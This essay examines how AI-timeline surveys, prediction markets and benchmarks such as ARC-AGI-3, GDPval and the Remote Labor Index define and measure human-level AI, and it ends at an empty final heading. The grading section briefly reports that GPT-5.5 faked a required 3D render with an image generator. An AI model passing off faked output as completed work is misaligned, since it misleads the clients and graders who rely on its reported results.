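
### How a survey produces a year

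AI Impacts has run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, say how many years it will take before a milestone is that likely to have been reached. The others see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by the end of each. Either way, each respondent supplies three points on a curve of probability rising over time.

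The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's points, from a family called gamma distributions. In the simplest case, the probability that the milestone arrives within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of years until the person gives it even odds. If $m$ is 20, the person thinks there is a 10% chance within about 3 years and a 90% chance within about 66. Finally, the analysts average everybody's curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

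That year can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people have curves of this simple shape and give even odds at 10, 20 and 200 years. The average curve reaches 50% after about 25.5 years, because the third person's curve rises so slowly. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, took the median of the curves' parameters instead, which would give 20 years in this example. Reanalysing AI Impacts' 2016 answers this way moved the headline date from 2061 to 2058. They also point out that a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

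### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey with two questions about when human-level AI will arrive. Most respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group gave dates for the full automation of labour, which arrives when engineers could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts has kept both questions in later surveys.

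| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Only some of the respondents answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation.

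AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 21% in 2016. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The respondents had seen neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra when they answered, although the headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

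The averages also hide large disagreements. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict people's answers. If the dates came mainly from knowledge of the field, we would expect experience to matter at least as much as where someone went to university.

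### Two questions about nearly the same event

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist largely of tasks. Full automation should therefore become possible at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. In all four surveys, respondents placed full automation more than half a century after HLMI.

In 2022 and 2023, both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and told respondents to ignore jobs like jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. A delay between machines being able to do a job and people using them for it should therefore not explain the difference between the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), mistakenly describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Language models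 did most of the drafting, and the report's researchers checked the text but missed the mistake.

Respondents may have made the same mistake. The word "occupation", unlike "task", suggests employers, licences and customers, and telling respondents to ignore these may have little effect.

The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a childminder or a priest will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. This seems to me the most plausible explanation for the gap, but nobody has tested it separately, and Grace and colleagues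 say they don't know the cause.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the AI commentator Zvi asked whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to have so little effect for generations. They may not, since different people answered the two questions and no one had to defend both dates. But the two groups should have given similar answers if they were estimating the same event.

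Smaller changes to the question also move the date. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years gave HLMI even odds within 17 years, while those given fixed periods and asked for probabilities gave it even odds within 34. Mathematically, both sets of answers describe the same curve of probability over time. Grace and colleagues also asked people what fraction of the way to human level their research area had come since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

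AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the finding that researchers see a real risk of human extinction by pointing out that four variations of the question got similar answers. That is a reasonable test, and by the same test AI Impacts' forecasts of the date are much less reliable.

A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the 2023 answers to both questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The HLMI answers alone give a slightly better than even chance by 2048. The analysis advises against quoting a single median year.

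### Whether respondents react to the definition

There is some evidence that forecasters give later dates when the definition of human-level AI is more demanding. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. When AI Impacts asked a few years later about machines that could do every task, and do it more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2061.

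But in 2019 Zhang and colleagues used an even easier definition. They asked respondents when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no requirement about price. Yet the answer was 2060, two years later than the date they had calculated from the 2016 data for the harder definition. Researchers might have become more pessimistic between the surveys, which would hide the effect of the easier definition. When Zhang and colleagues put the original question to 49 people who had answered it in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

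### The missing correlation

If HLMI dates are estimates of a real event, we might expect them to fit the same people's predictions for the nearer future. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing slowly should give late dates for both HLMI and a machine that can fold laundry.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 266 of their respondents, who had each given dates for about three nearer milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. They estimated

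$$\log(\text{years to milestone}) = a + b \times \log(\text{years to HLMI})$$

If $b$ were 1, someone who expected HLMI to take twice as long as a colleague expected would also expect the milestones to take twice as long. If $b$ were 0, knowing one date would not help predict the other. Zhang and colleagues fitted two versions of the model and estimated $b$ at 0.067 and 0.045, which means that doubling the expected time to HLMI adds only 3% to 5% to the expected time to a milestone. The p-values were 0.695 and 0.785, so if there were no relationship, chance would produce estimates at least this far from zero about 70% and 79% of the time, respectively.

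There could still be a weak relationship, since the first estimate has a standard error of 0.165 and is compatible with values from about −0.26 to 0.39. People's answers to such questions are also noisy, and random error in the HLMI dates would make a real relationship look weaker. But the data fairly clearly rule out the possibility that most researchers apply a single view about the speed of AI to everything.

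It also doesn't follow that HLMI is a mirage. As Grace argued about uneven skills, the date when AI matches people at everything depends on the last skill it acquires. Someone could reasonably expect machines to fold laundry in five years but take a century to master the last skill, so their HLMI date would be a guess about that skill.

The finding makes the long-range forecasts harder to check early. If people's dates for near milestones, such as laundry, had correlated with their dates for HLMI, we could have seen who was right about the near ones and trusted their HLMI dates more.

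Forecasts of nearer-term milestones have a mixed record. The 2016 survey respondents expected AI to reach about four of them by the start of 2022, and it reached two. That isn't bad overall, but they gave AI a 50% chance of playing a large set of Atari games well by 2033, and Google DeepMind achieved this in 2020.

### A conditional median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that defined AGI in more detail than most definitions do. To qualify, a system on sale to the public has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote on the same page describes the target as beating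 the top human performance on most non-physical work, a different standard that would presumably be met later.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

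It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the year applies only if AGI comes before 2100. Without that condition,

$$P(\text{by 2050}) \approx 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

so the odds are against it. By 2065 the probability is about $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. An unconditional probability of 50% needs a conditional one of $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058.

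This calculation is approximate because it multiplies a group's medians. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second answers 80% and 90%, and the third 90% and 20%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each member's own answers gives 25%, 72% and 18%, and the median of those is 25%. With other answers, the calculation could give too low a figure. To get the exact median, the Institute would need to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

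The experts were also predicting what other experts will say. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the same panel, had already objected that the Institute reported a forecast of panelists' opinions as if it were the probability of rapid AI progress. The Institute changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI in 2030 is closest to the rapid scenario.

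Who answers also seems to matter at least as much as the definition. The Institute's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI, since it excludes physical work, allows some failures and can cost more than people. Its panel answered 16 months after AI Impacts' last respondents and had seen much better models, but its conditional median was eight years later than theirs. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

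A poll from October 2026 points in the other direction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when there would be a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the middle respondent expected such a system by about 2031. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, and people who follow AI news closely may have been keener to take part, but more than a fifth of the respondents were asked to forecast something they believed had already happened.

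### Metaculus, Hassabis and AI Futures

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and update forecasts, needs questions that its staff can settle. Its question on "weakly general" AI therefore lists four tests that a single system must pass. The system must convince judges that it is human in a text conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. In a stronger version of the question, the system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, score highly on exam and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model Ferrari.

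The forecasters are predicting something clearly defined that isn't quite human-level AI. A program that could do every office job would fail the stronger question's tests if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car, and a machine that passed them might still be a poor accountant. The date depends on whichever test proves hardest. One of the weaker question's tests is modelled on the defunct Loebner Prize competition, so the date may partly depend on when someone arranges a suitable conversation.

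According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts of the time until human-level AI fell from 50 years to five by 2025, including forecasts for definitions that require robotics. In late July 2026, the site's median dates were August 2028 for the weaker definition and October 2032 for the stronger one.

Executives mostly give their dates in interviews, without fixed criteria. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, said in January 2025 that it was probably three to five years away. In March 2025 he said five to ten years. At Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. That is two or three years earlier than the middle of his March range, which was late 2032, but barely different from his estimate of January 2025. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have been describing one broad expectation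 in slightly different ways.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts a narrower milestone, an automated coder able to do all the programming at an AI company. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI reaching superhuman coding in March 2027. That December the group released a new model whose dates for full coding automation were about three years later than the old model's, mainly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier. The group explains its assumptions in unusual detail, so others can see why the date changed. But the date moved by years while the definition stayed much the same, so defining the target more clearly didn't by itself make the forecast stable.

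In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separately forecasts when AI will be able to do knowledge work and when it will actually do it, two events that other forecasters often combine. He gives even odds that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and even odds that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after that. If someone asked him when AI would "replace office workers", he could reasonably give either date.

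Forecasts about the next year or so are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written partly with AI Futures, compares the results of a survey about 2025 with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and how long those tasks would take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that the experts expected by December had already happened.

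### Seventy years of predictions

Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions are famous but may not be representative. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for predictors because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that they won't look foolish soon.

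Armstrong and Sotala also checked a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, and found no evidence for it. Their best-known claim was that experts' predictions looked much like everybody else's. Katja Grace later traced that claim to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their collection of predictions therefore doesn't show that experts know no more about the date than other people do.

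It is also hard to learn much from failed predictions, because they are mostly the ones that gave early dates. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it gave a date within 22 years. Donald Michie's 1972 poll helps correct for this, since its median answer was about fifty years, or around 2022. ChatGPT was released in November of that year. On most definitions of human-level AI, Michie's respondents were much closer than Simon, whether through good judgement or luck.

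In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast time until HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18, a drop of 27 years over eight years. The last answer, from the 2024 survey, falls within the suspicious range of 15 to 25 years, but if researchers always said "about twenty years", the forecast would have stayed the same from one survey to the next.

### Learning from the trend

That shift is the best argument for taking the surveys seriously. Respondents may have only a vague idea of what HLMI is, but if the vagueness stays the same, changes in their answers can still reflect real changes in AI, just as bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high can still show that you are losing weight. Sarma and colleagues take roughly this view. They don't trust the exact years, but they think the movement towards earlier dates is robust because it appears in surveys, prediction platforms and models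 based on computing power, and under several definitions.

The wording of the two AI Impacts questions changed the forecast date by decades but made little difference to how quickly the forecasts shortened. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast time to HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the time to full automation fell from 142 years to 93, a drop of 35% in both cases. By December 2024, they had fallen by a further 25% and 20% respectively.

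From 2016 to 2022, however, the two forecasts moved in opposite directions. The predicted time to HLMI fell by 18%, while the predicted time to full automation rose by 18%. So the two measures haven't always had the same error, and their agreement since then covers only two intervals. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably affected the answers. Researchers had new evidence about what AI could do, but the people around them had also suddenly started talking about AGI, and it's hard to separate these effects in a survey. The different methods aren't fully independent either, since Metaculus forecasters and survey respondents read about each other's predictions.

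Researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI much earlier but changed their forecasts for the steps on the way only a little. For the 32 tasks that AI Impacts included in both its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the even-odds date moved only one year earlier on average.

A steady trend in forecasts is also a little strange, because people who use all the evidence they have should be about as likely to move their next forecast earlier as later. If researchers in 2022 had expected to give an earlier date the following year, they should have given it in 2022. AI Impacts' HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, but this would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that researchers have been too slow to adjust. If they have been, the 2042 forecast is probably still too late.

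## How anyone would know that human level had been reached

A convincing test of the claim that AI has reached human level would need tasks that represent everything the claim covers, a fair human baseline (a measurement of how well particular people do on the same tasks), and a pass mark set before the results are known. Every existing test lacks at least one of these.

### Samples and baselines

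Suppose a tester draws ten tasks at random from all the work people do, and passes any AI that can do at least eight of them. An AI that can do 80% of all work would pass about two times in three, but one that can do only 60% would still pass about one time in six. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck. But real testers rarely choose tasks at random; they tend to choose ones that are easy to mark, and a high score on those is weak evidence that the AI can do the rest.

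The human baseline can be just as hard to define. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people did on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The average person solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles, but for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution. Human level is therefore around 70% if AI is compared with the average person, and almost 99% if it is compared with whoever did best on each puzzle.

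In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI's abilities, draws on that review and treats a rigorous human comparison as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting such a claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, lists what testers should disclose, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how their test differed from the AI's. The human image-labelling score that a program beat in 2015 would look weak by such a standard because it came from one person.

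A fair baseline can still mislead if the AI has practised under exactly the conditions of the test. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Building Artificial Intelligence?*, called "human-level performance" a meaningless yardstick as researchers were then using it. His example was a DeepMind program playing the video game *Breakout* at a supposedly human level. He found that even adjusting the brightness of the screen made it play far worse, though people hardly notice such changes. He wanted researchers to reserve the phrase for tests in which a system learns from few examples, copes with situations unlike its training and takes on new tasks.

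### Conversation, jobs and ten tasks

Alan Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950, compares a machine directly with a person. A judge exchanges typed messages with both and tries to identify the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 fooled them 56% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from chance.

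The result meets Turing's standard, but it also shows a weakness in the test. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks back into questions, fooled judges 23% of the time. GPT-4o, a far more capable system, fooled them 21% of the time. A test that barely separates those two is measuring something other than general ability, probably how well a system imitates casual chat. The human baseline is also strange, because if being chosen as the human half the time is human level, the real people who competed against GPT-4.5 fell well below it.

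Nilsson's 2005 employment test samples tasks much better, since it covers the jobs people are paid to do. But a full version would be enormously expensive, because someone would have to try out a system in hundreds of occupations, for long enough to see how it handled a difficult customer or a change of manager. The result would also be a percentage of jobs, and Nilsson does not specify how close to 100% it must be to count as human level.

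The bet between Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus has a deadline and a pass mark of eight out of ten tasks, but the tasks are not a representative sample of human work. Four come from the list Marcus had offered Elon Musk, with only the cooking task left out. Three more are writing short biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases and quickly learning a new video game. For the remaining three, AI has to produce a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement.

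Hardly anybody could do even one of those last three. An AI that failed all of them could score at most seven, so to pass it would have to do something that almost no human can. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage specified eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. That seems right, but a system could deserve to be called general well before it reached eight.

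People could still argue over whether an AI had met a pass mark fixed in advance. Many mathematicians would rank the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with any Nobel-winning discovery, though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. But Levent Alpöge steered Claude towards the approach that worked, and the judges would have to decide whether that counts as "little" human involvement.

### How people did on ARC-AGI-3

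ARC-AGI-3 is the most careful recent attempt to compare people and machines on something new to both. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. They define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Players have a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but nobody tells them the rules or the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that culture and schooling would help as little as possible. They published 25 games and kept the other 110 private to stop developers from training on them.

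The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

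To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. That is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

A typical person may not be able to solve every game, and nobody has shown that any one person could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two out of 14 finished another. Each participant tried about nine games in a session, so the 100% describes what the participants achieved between them.

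The baseline for each level is now the median number of moves among the players who completed it. Players who got stuck don't count, so an ordinary tester scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%. The foundation first used the second-best player's move count, but found that one lucky choice early in a level could decide who came second. It switched to the median after the launch, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

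A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get a striking result. That is too harsh, because the foundation wanted to know whether people can learn these games without training, and two successes out of ten are enough to settle that. But the commenter is right that the headline compared machines' average score with a human result on games selected because somebody had solved them.

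### Astra's two scores

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that feeds the model each game and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long history when it would otherwise run out of room. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at several levels of reasoning effort, using games that aren't public.

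| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored almost the same with the adapter however much it reasoned, but without the adapter it was far behind even at maximum effort. Its main difficulty was apparently keeping track of what it had already worked out.

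OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games. At the time, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed those two settings, the score rose to 38.3%. People who took the test could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person.

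ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special software. Before the launch, it tested a harness that researchers had developed using a few of the games. With it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in the first result presumably came from the people who wrote the harness. The adapter isn't specialised in this way, since it uses settings from OpenAI's ordinary products. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

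The choice of human matters as much as the choice of harness. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is about right, Astra beats that tester on either harness. The estimate is for the public games, and the private ones are harder for people too, so Astra's lead may be larger. The median player who completed each level is a higher bar. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than that player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. On the standard harness it fell short of that baseline, with a score of 62.7%, which would mean about 26% more moves if it had finished every level with the same efficiency.

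Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished. If people also finish 42% of the private games they attempt, each finished game costs about $35 with human players, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. In Grace's terms, Astra had reached human level at any cost on these games, but not human level at human cost.

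### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

ARC Prize had said in advance that a system would beat its test if it matched human efficiency on private games it had never seen. ARC Prize accepts that Astra, with the adapter, "matched and surpassed human parity" by this measure. It also admits that it wrongly predicted AI would still need more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

But ARC Prize had also said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and all take place on the same kind of small grid. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Supporters of Astra could fairly object that ARC Prize had introduced its human data with the words "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human". That sentence was a slogan, though, and small puzzle games are a small part of what humans learn.

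There is some evidence that equal scores can conceal different ways of learning. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared successful attempts with those of AI agents other than Astra. Half of the human attempts included a rule described only roughly, such as that an enemy follows the player, compared with 14% of the AI attempts. The agents often recorded exact distances and timings. People also explored without a particular hypothesis more often than the agents did. Part of the difference may come from comparing people's speech with the agents' written records. Still, a learner who relies on exact coordinates might do badly in places that don't provide them, such as a kitchen.

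High scores on the public games are much weaker evidence than Astra's. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that agents scored near the maximum on those 25 games, but warns that the games may have been in recent models' training data. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Tests on paid work

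Two newer tests come closer to Nilsson's idea. The first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in which people work mainly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

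Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the other, the *Remote Labor Index*, from projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Decoder puts the total value of its 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another wanted an advertisement for a tree-care company. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

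| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240 real projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | Not compared | 15.8% |

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the February figures. On GDPval, experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 60% of the time, preferred the professional's work 26% of the time, and called it a tie the other 14%. If human level means that graders prefer the AI's work at least as often as a professional's, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed it on this test. In the same month, the best model on the Remote Labor Index matched the freelancer on 10 of 240 projects.

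The graders' questions are too similar to explain much of this gap. Brand and Burnham suggest two better explanations, that the freelance projects take people about four times as long and that models are weaker at visual work than at text. The first now looks doubtful, because in July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that, within the index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

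That leaves the type of work as the more likely reason, and neither test samples types of work evenly. The index includes only projects whose results graders can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design and animation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Someone could choose GDPval to report that AI was close to human level at office work, or the index to report that it was far away.

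Scores also depend on the software and time models are given. In the first round of the index, models had one hour per project and few of the programs they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise their drafts. With this setup, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Some of the improvement since February must come from the changes in setup, but nobody has published how much.

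Human level on the Remote Labor Index is probably closer to 50% or 60% than to 100%. A second freelancer of equal skill would presumably do at least as well as the first on only half the projects, or somewhat more if there were many ties. Fable 5 scored far below even 50%. The Center let it spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average client had paid.

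Grading is also becoming harder. One project required GPT-5.5 to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and faked the picture with an image generator, which a grader could tell only by opening the 3D file. An AI grader that the Center tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%.

Even the same answers can produce very different numbers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1% for Astra on a version of Agents' Last Exam, the test of office work on which OpenAI had reported 59.3% for the model. The score probably includes credit for partly correct work, so an employer who needs finished work would care more about the pass rate.

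In both GDPval and the index, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It never has to ask a client what they meant, deal with a colleague or revise the work after complaints. Brand and Burnham therefore think even a perfect score would show that people could delegate many tasks to AI, not that AI could take over whole jobs. No one has yet run Nilsson's test.

### The claims of 2026

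Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already had human-level intelligence. They said critics were demanding perfection or expertise in everything, and no human has either. That is a fair complaint about some definitions, but Todd, who assessed models from the same period against the DeepMind grid, concluded that they fell short of typical skilled adults in several important areas. The two sides mostly agreed on what the models could do, but disagreed about how much of human ability a system needs to count as human-level.

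The claims in September were less careful. Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, who had already dated AGI's arrival to March, wrote that it had arrived with Astra. As the AGI Society points out, neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had commercial reasons to say AGI had arrived, since Brockman's company was preparing to sell shares to the public and Huang's company supplies it with chips.

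Toby Walsh confidently predicted to Information Age that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his standard is very demanding because critics can try thousands of tasks and need only one failure. A similar search would also find things that a child or a calculator can do and an adult human can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, made the stronger objection that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI until there is a stable definition of AGI.

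The AGI Society, which runs the conference series that began in Memphis in 2008, tried to judge it anyway. A week after the launch, it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including Turing's, Nilsson's, Wozniak's coffee test and the ten tasks. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and no direct Astra results for many of the proposed tests, including Turing's, for which it had to rely on earlier GPT models. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question in mathematics, appeared within days of the claims, but OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had found it and Astra had only helped to check it.

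Other results make September look less like a turning point. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. That was the same score as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. TNW also cites *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five published scores after the launch, not always in its own favour. According to one evaluation specialist, small changes like these are normal while testers finish their runs, but they are awkward for a company announcing a new era based on its own published scores.

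### Moving goalposts

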